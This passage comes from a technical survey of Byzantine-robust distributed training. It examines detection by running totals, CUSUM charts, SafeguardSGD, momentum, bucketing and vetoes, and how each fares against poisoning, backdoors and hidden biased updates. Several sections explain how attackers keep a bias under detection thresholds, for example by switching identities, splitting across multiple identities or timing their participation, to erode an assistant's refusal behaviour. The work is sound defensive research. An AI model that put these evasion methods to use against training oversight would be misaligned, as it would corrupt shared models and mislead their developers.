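The bias in the example was half of δσ, but in the theorem's worst case it is proportional to √δ·σ, which is larger when δ is small. If 1% of contributors are Byzantine, δ is 0.01 but √δ is 0.1.

The difference comes from which assumptions about honest noise are justified. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that if the noise follows a bell curve, the unavoidable error in estimating a mean is of order δσ. If the only assumption is that the variance is at most σ², the error is of order √δ·σ, because two almost identical distributions can have very different means if they differ in the tails. The rare gradients in the proof are about 5.5σ from the usual ones. Under a bell curve, an honest contributor would send something so extreme less than once in ten million updates, so the server could safely discard it. Under the variance bound alone, such a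 gradient may be honest and important. In the all-honest problem, a cut at 3σ would discard every rare gradient and send the model to the wrong optimum, even with no attacker. Medians can lose a minority's data in a similar way.

The right assumption depends on the task. Karimireddy and colleagues report that gradient noise is nearly bell-shaped in standard image recognition with large batches. They expect heavier tails with language data and with datasets that have some rare classes. The larger figure is therefore probably more relevant for a shared language model.

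Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, prove a related limit that depends on the quality of the aggregation rule. The rule's robustness guarantee, κ, means that its squared error never exceeds κ times the honest variance. In training without momentum, the error from noise can stay at order κσ²/μ. Their simplest case has no attacker and two honest contributors, each with noise of either +σ or −σ. The rule makes no error when the two noise values match, but when they differ it is off by √κ·σ, always in the same direction. The average bias is therefore √κ·σ/2, and the model settles √κ·σ/(2μ) from the optimum, which is about 2.9 when κ = 1/3, σ = 1 and μ = 0.1. Each round's error is within the guarantee, but together the errors have the same effect as training on a different loss. Ruan and colleagues built this rule to be as bad as the guarantee allows, so a real median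 need not behave like it. The result still shows that limiting each round's error is not enough to keep the final model near the optimum.

### How rules without memory did on image tasks

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the problem on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a small network, ResNet-20, with 25 contributors for 100 passes through the data. Each contributor used batches of 32, small enough to leave plenty of noise that could hide an attack. They used the attack from *A Little Is Enough* and compared five aggregation rules without memory: the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates), the trimmed mean, Krum and their own rule, centred clipping, which shortens any update that lies too far from the previous round's result and then averages.

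Under the attack, all five rules were significantly less accurate than a plain average with no attacker, even centred clipping, which usually did best in the experiments. The number of attackers is unclear, because the main text gives five of 25 for this attack but the appendix gives 11 for the same comparisons. A drop caused by 44% of the contributors would be less worrying than one caused by 20%. The experiments measured overall accuracy, which is easier to monitor than an assistant's willingness to help with one kind of harmful request.

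In theory, noise can cause error even when every contributor is honest, and an experiment by Ruan and colleagues supports this. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 17 contributors, using four robust aggregation rules, including Krum and the coordinate-wise median. With similar data for every contributor, batches of a single example and no attack, the rules without memory did much worse than averaging with momentum, but they came close to it once the contributors used momentum too. A batch of one is an extreme setting, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a language model trained with big batches.

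### Contributors that can change only their own data

In the theory so far, a Byzantine contributor can send any numbers. A weaker attacker might have to run the agreed training software correctly and be able to tamper only with its own data, which is called data poisoning. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) worked out how much this restriction affects a model's performance on new data. They studied uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model's loss on any example can change if one honest training example changes. A model that is more sensitive to such changes can do worse on new data.

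They analysed a rule that averages the n − f gradients that agree best with one another. Data poisoning by f of n contributors adds sensitivity of order f/(n − f), while arbitrary updates add at least order √(f/(n − 2f)) when f is at least a third of n. For five bad contributors out of 15, these expressions are 0.5 and 1. They also constructed a case in which the extra error on new data is larger under arbitrary updates than under data poisoning, by a factor of order (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)). That expression is 2 for five bad contributors out of 15 and about 3 for seven.

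Poisoning does less damage here for two reasons. A poisoned update is still a gradient of the agreed loss, so the loss function limits its size. The attacker also has to choose its data before training starts, while a contributor that can send anything can react to what the others send. When fewer than a third of contributors are bad, as with the example's five out of 25, the theory doesn't establish this kind of gap. But in simulations with 15 contributors, Boudou and colleagues found more error under arbitrary updates than under poisoning for every number of bad contributors from one to seven.

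The restriction helps much less against drift during training. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, compared the two kinds of attacker by how far training ends from the lowest honest loss. In the worst case, both leave an error of order (f/n)·ζ²/μ, where ζ² measures how much the honest contributors' true gradients differ. Boudou and colleagues explain that reducing the training loss depends on estimating the best direction, and that both attackers can spoil this estimate about equally.

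A server could partly enforce the restriction. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let a contributor show that its update came from data it had committed to earlier, without revealing the data. Such a proof would rule out invented gradients, but it wouldn't show that the data were acceptable.

This check would not remove the bias in the 25-contributor example. Suppose each contributor's data favour some value a, so that its own loss is 0.05(x − a)² and its gradient is 0.1(x − a). The 20 unshifted contributors have a = 0. A contributor with a = 5 sends 0.1x − 0.5 plus noise, which is the shifted update. With five such contributors, the average of a over all 25 is 1, and the model settles there. Their updates would be the same whether they had poisoned their data or honestly held data that favour 5.

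## Does remembering each contributor's past updates stop the drift?

A server that keeps a running total of each contributor's updates can detect a bias that is too small to see in any single round, and longer runs let it detect weaker biases. This works only if contributors keep the same identities and take part often. Even then, some bias always stays hidden, and the harm it does depends on whether the honest contributors' data counteract the drift.

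### Noise partly cancels, but a steady bias does not

Suppose the server subtracts the true gradient from each of one contributor's updates and adds up the differences over T rounds. Independent noise with standard deviation σ typically adds up to σ√T, while a bias of b in every round adds up to bT. The total bias is therefore b√T/σ standard deviations of the summed noise, which grows with T.

In the example with 25 contributors, σ is 1 and five contributors shift each of their updates by 0.5. After 64 rounds, each of these contributors' shifts add up to 32, while the noise in each contributor's total has a standard deviation of 8. If the server flags any total more than four standard deviations from its expected value, a check at round 64 has an even chance of flagging each shifted contributor. By round 144 the chance is about 98%. Even if the server repeats the check after each of 3,600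 rounds, the chance of it ever flagging any of the 20 honest contributors is below 10%.

By round 64 the model has moved to about x = 0.47 on average, so the assistant's failure rate is 3.9%, still under the 5% limit. Once the server removes the five contributors, training on the honest data moves the model back toward 0.

The server doesn't have the true gradient, but it can compare each total with the median of all 25. The five shifted totals move that median by only about 0.3 standard deviations of the noise, no matter how large their shift is.

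Weaker biases take much longer to detect, because the number of rounds needed grows with the inverse square of the bias. A bias of 0.05 takes 6,400 rounds to detect, which is more than an entire run like Covenant-72B's. In the example, such a bias does little harm, because the model settles at x = 0.1, where its failure rate is 2.4%. But if the honest data pulled a tenth as strongly, the assistant's failure rate would exceed the 5% limit after about 1,400 rounds, and if they didn't pull at all, it would do so after 750.

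### Control charts for contributors

A total that starts at round one responds slowly to a bias that starts late. Suppose a contributor is honest for 3,000 rounds and then begins to shift its updates by 0.5. The noise in its total already has a standard deviation of 55, so the accumulated shift takes about 470 rounds to reach four standard deviations. By then the model in the example is almost at x = 1, with a failure rate close to 6%.

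Factories have the same problem with machines that slip out of adjustment, and a common tool for it is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. Let zₜ be a contributor's deviation in round t, measured in standard deviations. The chart tracks

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when Sₜ passes a level h. The allowance k is usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect. For an honest contributor, subtracting k every round keeps bringing S back to zero, so old noise doesn't pile up. With k = 0.25 and h = 21.7, a standard approximation gives an average delay of about 83 rounds for a shift of 0.5, whenever it starts. The chance of any false alarm among 20 honest contributors in 3,600 rounds is again just under 10%. However, a shift of 0.05 is smaller than the allowance, so the chart would take more than 100,000 rounds on average to flag it.

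Xie, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring*, adapted this kind of chart to federated learning, where the probability distribution of honest updates is unknown and a false-alarm rate is therefore hard to set. They assume that the first rounds are free of attacks and use them to find the few directions in which updates mostly vary. The server then measures how much of each update lies outside those directions, ranks the contributors by that amount and monitors the ranks. If all contributors draw their data from the same distribution, the ranks behave predictably and the operator can choose the average time between false alarms. The method worked on handwritten digits. But the chart would not detect a bias that lies within the directions found in the first rounds, and a contributor that was biased from the start would influence which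 directions those are.

### SafeguardSGD

Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, built running totals into a training algorithm, SafeguardSGD. In each round the server does the following:

1. It adds each contributor's gradient to two totals, one for a short window of rounds and one for a long window. A total restarts from zero when its window ends.
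2. For each window it picks a reference contributor, whose total lies within a set distance of the totals of more than half the contributors. This does the job of a median for long lists of numbers.
3. It permanently removes any contributor whose total, in either window, is more than twice that distance from the reference.
4. It averages the current gradients of everyone it still trusted at the start of the round, and updates the model.

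The distance threshold grows with the square root of the window's length, as does the noise in an honest contributor's total. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the server never removes an honest contributor. A Byzantine contributor can avoid removal only by keeping its total close to the others'. If a share α of the contributors is Byzantine, the combined bias they can add to the average gradient over T rounds is of order α√T, compared with up to order αT without the test.

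From this they prove that, after enough rounds, a fixed fraction of the models produced during training are approximately local minima, meaning that their gradient is close to zero and there is almost no direction in which the loss curves downward. The proof needs the short window to show that the loss keeps falling and the long one to show that the model doesn't get stuck at a saddle point. It also assumes that all honest contributors have the same true gradient and that their noise never exceeds a fixed size.

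They tested the algorithm by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 140 passes through the data, with ten contributors, four of them Byzantine. The windows were one pass and six passes long. Without attackers, accuracy was 91.7%. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which in this test shifted the gradients by 0.3 standard deviations, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all ended with accuracy between 21% and 23%. SafeguardSGD caught all four attackers within 150 rounds and reached 91.75%.

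Other attacks in the same experiments escaped detection. In the most damaging one, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed against their own algorithm, the attackers sent the negative of the true gradient, scaled by 0.6 to stay just inside the threshold. The server caught none of the attackers, and accuracy fell to 89.3%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 68% to 60%. When the attackers scaled by 0.7 instead, the server caught some of them and accuracy recovered.

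The server also caught nobody when four of the ten contributors trained for 140 passes on systematically wrong labels, swapping class 0 with class 9, class 1 with class 8 and so on. Allen-Zhu and colleagues regard this as harmless because overall accuracy did not fall. The result is less reassuring for a value constraint, because a shared assistant could become worse at refusing one kind of request while its overall accuracy stayed high.

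The windows guard against attackers that save up their allowance. An earlier method compared totals over the whole run, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues defeated it with attackers that behave honestly most of the time and use up the whole run's allowance in five consecutive passes. In the first half of training, sending gradients multiplied by −5 made the network's weights diverge within a single pass. But restarting the totals also gives an attacker a fresh allowance in every window. Under the four-standard-deviation test with windows of 64 rounds, a contributor that shifts each update by 0.1 standard deviations would probably get through all 3,600 rounds, although a single total for the whole run would show a deviation of six standard deviations.

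Karimireddy and colleagues also object that removing a contributor for good is risky if the decision is wrong. They add that the assumption of strictly bounded noise rules out even normally distributed noise, though Allen-Zhu and colleagues explain that a weaker condition on the tails would be enough. Karimireddy and colleagues also point out that the server uses a gradient before it acts on the test, so every attacker can get one update applied before being removed. In their experiment, attackers used that update to send random numbers with a standard deviation of 100 million, and the model never recovered. A limit on the size of each update would stop that attack, so SafeguardSGD needs per-update screening as well as a record of past updates.

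### Worker momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a method that removes nobody. Each contributor i keeps its own running average of gradients, called momentum, and sends that instead of the latest gradient gᵢ:

mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ

With β = 0.99, this averages over roughly the last 100 rounds. Averaging shrinks the noise but does not change a steady bias. In the example, the standard deviation of an honest contributor's message falls from 1 to 0.07, so a shift of 0.5 goes from half a standard deviation to about seven. The median now works much better, because the five Byzantine contributors can move it by only about 0.02, whatever they send. The model settles near x = 0.2, with a failure rate of about 2.9%.

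The server can combine the messages with any good robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centred clipping, which starts from the previous round's result, v, and computes

v + (1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

The last factor pulls any message further than τ from v back to a distance of τ, so one contributor can move the result by at most τ/n. With v = 1, τ = 0.5 and the five values from the earlier example (0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 50), the 50 counts as 1.5 and the result is 1.16, compared with a plain mean of 10.86.

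With momentum, the average squared gradient of the loss over T rounds is at most of order √(σ²(1/n + δ)/T), where δ is the Byzantine share. This bound goes to zero as training continues, whereas methods that can't link a contributor's updates across rounds can be left with a permanent error. The proof needs only a limit on the noise variance, but for centred clipping it covers a Byzantine share of at most 10%, so it doesn't apply to the example, where five of the 25 contributors are Byzantine. The bound for centred clipping also has a constant of 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise.

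In practice the method tolerates more. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with 25 contributors, momentum generally helped all five aggregation rules, and centred clipping with momentum nearly matched the accuracy of training without attackers. The paper reports a strength of 1.06 standard deviations for the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. This suggests that 11 contributors used the attack rather than five, because the same formula would give only 0.25 with five. If so, the defence held with 44% of the contributors Byzantine.

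### A bias in one direction among a million

SafeguardSGD and centred clipping both measure the overall distance between long lists of numbers. This makes them well suited to countering the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which shifts every parameter at once. If an attacker shifts every parameter by 0.3 standard deviations, then after 100 rounds the distance between the attacker's total and an honest total should be a little over twice the distance between two honest totals. Consistent with this, Allen-Zhu and colleagues measured distances of 5.3 to 6.3 between honest contributors and at least 12.5 between an honest and a Byzantine one.

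A bias aimed at a single behaviour might affect only a few directions. Suppose there are a million parameters with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and a contributor shifts its updates by 0.5 along one direction. After T rounds, the summed updates of two honest contributors are about √(2,000,000 × T) apart, and the bias has added 0.5T in one direction. In its experiments, SafeguardSGD removed contributors at about 1.5 times the typical distance. The biased contributor would reach that distance after 10 million rounds. A test along only the affected direction would need 64 rounds, but the server could run it only if that direction were known.

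### A guarantee about the loss is not a guarantee about values

The theorems for both methods show that training reaches models where the gradient of the training loss is small, but not that those models satisfy C(θ) ≤ 0. The constraint holds if a small gradient means that the model is near the best one, and the best one is well inside the limit. But the loss may be almost flat along some direction that affects the constrained behaviour. The gradient along that direction is then close to zero wherever the model is, so the model can drift with almost nothing to pull it back, even though the theorems hold.

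Neither paper works out how far the model could drift in such a direction, but the calculation is short. Both theorems use a step size that gets smaller for longer runs, η = c/√T for some constant c. Suppose a share δ of the contributors pushes along the flat direction, each with the largest bias that still hides in the noise. The drift is then the step size, times the number of rounds, times δ, times that bias. The size of the hidden bias depends on the server's memory:

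- A server that judges each round alone can miss a bias of about σ. The drift is of order cδσ√T.
- Momentum in the theorem averages over about √T rounds, which reduces the noise to about σ/T^(1/4). The drift is of order cδσT^(1/4).
- A total for the whole run reveals anything much above σ/√T per round. The drift is of order cδσ.

If a run becomes 16 times longer, the possible drift becomes four times as large without memory, twice as large with momentum, and no larger with whole-run totals. The long window in the theory of SafeguardSGD grows with the run length T but is shorter than the run. The same calculation for that window gives drift that grows as T^(3/16), so a run 16 times longer has about 1.7 times the possible drift. Memory slows the drift considerably and at best holds it at a fixed size, but in a flat direction it never makes the drift shrink toward zero.

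The fixed size can still be too large. Suppose the step size in the example is 0.1 and the run lasts 3,600 rounds. Each of the five biased contributors keeps its accumulated bias at two standard deviations, half of what the test allows. That is 120 over the run, or 0.033 per round. If the honest data pull the model back as before (μ = 0.1), it settles at x = 0.07 and the failure rate rises from 2% to 2.3%. If the loss is flat along x, the model moves by 2.4 and the failure rate reaches 11.6%.

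Noise in honest updates also moves the model in a flat direction, typically by 1.2 either way in this example, which could break the constraint without any attacker. Adding contributors reduces this movement. With 2,500 contributors, the noise would move the model by only about 0.12, but if a fifth of them were biased, their hidden bias would still move it by 2.4.

The danger is greatest when individual examples have opposing gradients along x that cancel on average but leave a lot of noise. In an assistant's training data, for instance, some examples might reward giving a user the benefit of the doubt while others penalise it. If moving along x made no difference to the loss on any example, every honest gradient would be zero there, and even a tiny bias would stand out. But a server that measures only overall distance can miss even that bias, because noise in the other directions hides it.

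### Changing identities

Totals and momentum help only if the server knows which updates came from the same contributor. In the example, a contributor with a bias of 0.5 could leave after 30 rounds, when its total is off by about 2.7 standard deviations, and return under a new name with no history.

A single operator can also use several identities at once, and doubling their number quadruples the detection time. If the operator behind the five biased contributors registers ten of the 25 instead, each needs a bias of only 0.25 to push the model equally hard, and detection takes 256 rounds rather than 64. Advance registration would prevent both tricks only if it tied each identity to a real organisation.

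In one version of SafeguardSGD, the server readmits all excluded contributors at fixed intervals and restarts its checks, so it can tolerate honest and Byzantine contributors swapping identities even every six passes. Accuracy stayed high under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. Readmission also lets contributors with a temporary fault return, but it gives known attackers another chance in every interval.

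### Contributors that take part only sometimes

Many federated systems include only some of the contributors in each round, which slows detection. The server needs about 64 updates from a contributor to detect a bias of 0.5. Collecting them takes 640 rounds if the contributor takes part in 10% of rounds, and 3,200 if it takes part in 2%. If a phone takes part only once, the server has no past updates from it to use.

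Sampling can also give attackers a temporary majority. If each of the 25 contributors has a 10% chance of taking part in a round, the five Byzantine ones outnumber the honest ones in about 7% of rounds. In those rounds, a rule based only on the current updates cannot be used to identify which group is honest.

Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, calculate how this risk adds up. If P is the probability that a round includes too many Byzantine contributors for the aggregation rule, and rounds are independent, the chance of at least one such round in W rounds is

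1 − (1 − P)ᵂ

They consider 200 contributors, 15% of them Byzantine, and a rule that is unsafe when about a third or more of the participants in a round are Byzantine. If each contributor takes part 2% of the time, the chance P that a given round is unsafe is about 21%, and the chance of at least one unsafe round in ten rounds is about 90%. Even with P = 0.1%, the chance of at least one over 3,600 rounds is 97%. The rule's guarantee doesn't cover an unsafe round, though such a round does not necessarily damage the model.

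Attackers can make this worse by choosing when to take part. If the five Byzantine contributors in the example take part in 40% of rounds and the honest ones in 10%, each group supplies two updates per round on average, so a fifth of the contributors sends half the updates. Maric and Abbas suggest holding updates back until enough contributors have sent one, and limiting the weight of anyone who takes part unusually often.

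Another solution, proposed by Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026) in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, is for the server to store the latest momentum from every contributor. In each round, the server combines fresh momentum from participants with stored momentum from everyone else, so the Byzantine share of its inputs always matches the share in the whole group. It also slightly shrinks a contributor's stored momentum in every round they miss.

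In the experiments, 25 contributors trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Of these, 20% were Byzantine, and about 10% of all contributors took part in each round. Two standard methods, one with momentum and one without, collapsed during the first pass through the data, even with centred clipping. The new method stayed stable and had the highest final accuracy in most settings, but it did badly with some other aggregation rules.

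The theory is again much stricter than the experiments. Otsuka and colleagues work through a simplified case with an illustrative constant for the aggregation rule. At 10% participation, the guarantee holds only if fewer than one contributor in 540 is Byzantine. They leave attacks that target stored momentum to future work. Such an attack seems plausible, because a single bad message keeps influencing the model while its sender is absent.

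Remembering past updates also takes storage. For a model like the one in *Agora*, with 8.6 billion parameters and 330 machines, storing one vector per machine, with one number for each parameter, would take about 5.7 terabytes at two bytes per number.

### Detectors that look for a change in behaviour

Some defences compare a contributor with its own past instead of adding up its deviations from the group. *STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) does this to defend against backdoors, which make a model misclassify images that contain a certain pattern. The server keeps a running average of each contributor's updates and checks whether the latest update points in a similar direction. It also groups the current updates by similarity and treats the more uniform group as suspect, since attackers share a goal. It discards the updates that both checks flag. Then, for each parameter, it reverses the step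 if the remaining contributors don't agree clearly enough on the direction.

Comparing contributors with their own past is suited to catching attackers that poison their data only now and then, every third round in the main experiments. It would probably miss a contributor that has pushed gently in the same direction since the first round, because that contributor's behaviour never changes. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) tracks the loss each contributor reports and looks for abrupt spikes, which a slow bias need not cause. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) combines a short and a long history of each contributor's gradients, partly to avoid confusing attackers with honest contributors whose data are poor. It reports that accuracy fell by only about 1% with up to 47.5% of contributors malicious.

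Tabassum and Wu tested their defence with 20 contributors, half of them taking part in each round. When 30% of contributors were malicious, the backdoor worked on 77.5% of the targeted CIFAR-10 images under plain federated averaging and 4.1% under the full defence. Overall accuracy fell from 78.1% to 72.6%. Remembering past updates was not the main reason the defence worked. When 10% of contributors were malicious, the backdoor still worked on 6.5% of targeted images with the history check alone, compared with 4.7% with the rule that reverses disputed steps, which uses no history.

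The defence was weaker when contributors had different kinds of data. On pictures of clothing, with 30% of contributors malicious, the backdoor worked on 3.6% of targeted images when everyone's data were similar and on 20.1% when the data were split most unevenly.

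## What if contributors honestly hold different values?

A steady bias is evidence of manipulation only if honest contributors agree on average. In that case, an honest contributor's deviations from the group mostly cancel over time, so a running total of deviations that keeps growing is suspicious. But honest disagreement about values produces the same growing total.

The five contributors out of 25 whose updates differ by 0.5 from everyone else's could be honest organisations whose users want an assistant that gives people more benefit of the doubt. The running totals and cumulative-sum charts described earlier would flag them just as they would attackers, because a patient manipulator who wanted a laxer assistant could send exactly the same sequence of updates.

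### A limit that longer records do not remove

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this problem into a theorem. Let fᵢ be contributor i's loss and f the average loss of the honest contributors. Their disagreement has an upper bound ζ², meaning that at every x

average over honest i of ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ²

Up to a share δ of the contributors may be Byzantine. For every training method, there are then smooth, μ-strongly convex losses on which its final model x̂ has an error of at least

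E[f(x̂)] − f(x*) ≥ c · δζ²/μ

where x* is the best model for the honest contributors and c is a positive constant.

The proof compares two cases, and the 25-contributor example fits it exactly. In the first case, everyone is honest. Twenty contributors have the loss 0.05x² and five have 0.05x² − 0.5x, so the average is 0.05x² − 0.1x and the best shared model is x = 1. In the second case, the five are Byzantine and only pretend to have that loss, so the best model for the 20 honest contributors is x = 0. The server receives the same losses from the same contributors in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. Choosing x = 0.5 puts it 0.5 away from the best model in both cases, and any other choice is further away in one of them.

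In general the two best models are √δ·ζ/μ apart, and a model halfway between them has an excess loss of δζ²/(8μ), or 0.0125 here. (The paper's appendix gives δζ²/(4μ), which is of the same order.)

The earlier limit applies only to methods that don't use information about who sent each update, so a server could avoid it by tracking each contributor. Tracking doesn't help here, because each contributor behaves identically in both cases. The theorem holds even if the method has access to every contributor's entire loss function, which provides at least as much information as any number of rounds. Larger batches and momentum reduce noise but not disagreement. When Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with a robust rule, the noise term in their guarantee shrank as training continued, but a term of order δζ² remained.

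The limit can be stricter if disagreement grows as the model moves. If one honest contributor's gradient is θ and another's is always 0, no fixed ζ² covers every θ. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore allow disagreement of up to ζ² + B²‖∇f‖², where B sets how fast it can grow. They prove that the Byzantine share must then be below 1/(2 + B²), instead of one half, for any method to have a guarantee. In the two-contributor example B² = 1, so the threshold is one third. With B² = 3 it would be one fifth, so five Byzantine contributors out of 25 would be too many.

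An exception arises when a single model is best for every honest contributor, which can happen when a large network fits everyone's data at once. Near that model all honest gradients approach zero, so attackers stand out, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the optimum if disagreement is mild enough. This could apply to contributors who know different things, such as chemistry and French, but not to those who want different answers to the same question, unless the model's input indicates whom it is serving.

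The problem is still open, so some designers set it aside. *LEAN* (2026), a method for federated fine-tuning with poorly connected contributors, assumes that everyone is honest so that it doesn't have to distinguish attackers from unusual honest contributors.

### How screening can exclude an honest minority

Screening can harm a minority even when nobody attacks. In the 25-contributor example, the model settled near x = 0.2 with momentum and a median. That is a success if the five unusual contributors are attackers. If they are honest, the best model for the group is x = 1, and the defence has removed four fifths of their influence. With the median but no momentum, the model reached about 0.98, because noise blurred the two groups together. Momentum reduces that noise, which makes both attackers and honest minorities easier to screen out.

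Karimireddy and colleagues found a related failure in the experiments for *Learning from History*. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, with no attackers. Half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to a second, an eighth to a third, and so on. Models trained with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum all stopped at about 75% accuracy, because they had learned only the two most common of the ten classes, which together made up three quarters of the images.

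Each of the 16 contributors computed its gradient from a single image, so most gradients in a typical round came from the two common classes. A rule based on the middle of the gradients then treated those from the rarer classes as outliers. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not hit this ceiling because they still use some of the rarer gradients.

The contributors in that experiment drew their data from the same shuffled pool, so they didn't disagree, and larger batches would have made their gradients similar. In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues sorted the images by class before dividing them among 20 contributors, so that contributors held different digits. Again, some digits were rare and nobody attacked. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. Larger batches can't fix this, because each contributor's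 gradient still reflects only its own digits.

An attacker can exploit differences among honest contributors without inventing any data. In an attack called mimic, all the Byzantine contributors copy one honest contributor, which gives that contributor's data extra weight. With five copiers among 25 contributors and a different mix of digits for each honest contributor, the coordinate-wise median reached 64% accuracy, compared with 93% for the plain average.

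The excluded data may be what keeps the model within the limit set by a value constraint. Suppose ordinary training adds 0.05 points to the assistant's failure rate each round, but examples of good refusals stop the rate from rising above 4.5%. Only five of the 25 contributors have those examples. With little noise, a median discards their correction every round, so the screen itself causes the failure rate to drift past the 5% limit after 60 rounds.

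A contributor can be a minority in this sense even if it holds most of the data. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested aggregation rules on real medical data split among four to six hospitals or regions. For heart disease, Switzerland had 6% of the training data and sent the most unusual updates, and the median gave it about half an equal share of influence. For skin images, the centre with the most unusual updates was the largest, with 53% of the data. The median also gave that centre about half an equal share, while the smallest centre got more than one and a half times its share.

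Weighting contributors by how much data they held caused the opposite problem. Because one skin-imaging centre held more than half the data, the weighted median always equalled that centre's update. The model's accuracy on another centre's patients fell from 74% with weighted averaging to 43% with the weighted median. When any one of the five smaller centres dropped out, the model trained by the remaining centres was at most 0.7 points less accurate on the absent centre's patients, so each of the five had gained almost nothing by taking part.

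Wrongly removing an honest contributor can do more harm than tolerating an attacker. When Malkani made the largest skin-imaging centre malicious, the loss of its honest data lowered the accuracy of four unweighted robust rules by 7.5 to 10.4 points. The attacks lowered it by only another 2.3 to 3.8 points. These experiments used simple linear models, so the figures may not apply to large networks.

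Some rules, such as centred clipping, exclude less. With no attackers, unweighted centred clipping was within 0.2 points of plain averaging on two of the medical tasks and 2.5 points better on the third. However, *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that clipping can give biased results when there are many outliers and honest data differ a lot. If attackers can only falsify the labels on their data, even plain averaging may be enough. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that, under such attacks, the error of plain averaging is of the best possible order when contributors' data differ enough.

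### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Bucketing is meant to make updates more representative before the server screens them. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of size s, averages each bucket and applies a rule such as the median to the averages. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s. But one Byzantine update can corrupt its bucket's average, so the Byzantine share of the inputs to the rule can grow by a factor of up to s.

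Suppose the updates from 25 contributors are averaged in buckets, and the median of those averages is used. Five attackers can spoil five of the 13 buckets if contributors are grouped in pairs, and five of nine, a majority, if they are grouped in threes. The same counts apply to five honest dissenters, so if there is no noise, they can't affect the median when contributors are grouped in pairs. With buckets of five, they would influence the median in about 95% of rounds, but so would five attackers.

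In the experiment with unevenly divided digits and no attackers, pairing raised the coordinate-wise median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6%. Under the mimic attack, pairing raised it from 64% to 79%. Small groups may not have enough members for pairing. Malkani points out that four hospitals can't use bucketing to guard against even one attacker, and six hospitals would have only three buckets.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. The server then applies a robust rule. If that rule's squared error is at most κ times the honest variance, mixing changes the guarantee to

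κ′ ≤ (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1)

The multiplying factor is about 0.16 when five of 250 contributors are Byzantine. It rises to 2 when five of 25 are, so the new guarantee is weaker than the old one for the smaller group, although mixing may still help in practice.

In one test, 17 contributors, four of them Byzantine attackers, had very different mixes of digits. Under the worst of five attacks, four aggregation rules reached 10% to 58% accuracy on their own, 36% to 43% with bucketing, and 70% to 79% with mixing. Training without attackers reached 98%.

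Mixing cannot remove the error of order (f/n)ζ² that the lower bound requires, and it can also suppress a minority's values. Suppose 20 contributors send 0 and five send 0.5, and the server allows for five attackers. Mixing averages each 0 with 19 other zeros, which leaves it at 0. It averages each 0.5 with the other four and 15 zeros, which lowers it to 0.125. The mean falls from 0.1 to 0.025, and the median is still 0.

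### Staying near the average or inside every limit

Robust aggregation is designed to keep each update near the honest contributors' average, while a value constraint requires the model to stay within a limit. Even perfect aggregation can move the model past that limit.

Suppose a hospital network and a school network train an assistant together, and let x be the share of questions about drug doses that it answers in full. The hospitals' data favour x = 90% and the schools' data favour 10%, with equal strength. The hospitals need at least 30%, and the schools will accept at most 40%. Averaging their updates moves the model to 50%, which is acceptable to the hospitals but not to the schools. If each network's loss is (x − a)²/2, where a is 90% for the hospitals and 10% for the schools, and the learning rate is 0.01, a model that starts at 35% crosses the schools' limit after about 40 rounds.

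Robust rules can make this worse. With 15 such hospital networks and 10 school networks, the average would settle at 58%, while a median without noise would settle at 90% because the hospital networks are the majority.

Distance from the average is also a poor measure of compliance. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that make a model less fair while keeping the attacker's updates within the normal range and the model's accuracy close to normal. Rules based on distance don't measure fairness, so they give no basis for rejecting such updates.

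The server can test a limit without knowing who is honest. In the 25-contributor example, the failure rate reaches 5% at x = 0.75 whether the five unusual contributors are dissenters or attackers, so an accurate test of the merged model could stop it there in both cases and keep it within the agreed limit. The theorem still applies. If the five are honest, the model falls short of the group's best point, x = 1, and if they are attackers, they have still moved it from 0 to 0.75.

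### Vetoes

The strictest way to protect stakeholders is to give each one a veto. The server then adopts a merged model only if it meets every stakeholder's constraint. The filters that Yoon and colleagues propose are weaker because they let a member block only its own gradients. In the hospital and school example, vetoes leave only the models from 30% to 40%, and the one at 40% has the lowest average loss. Moving from the unconstrained average to that model raises the hospital network's loss from 0.08 to 0.125 and lowers the school network's from 0.08 to 0.045.

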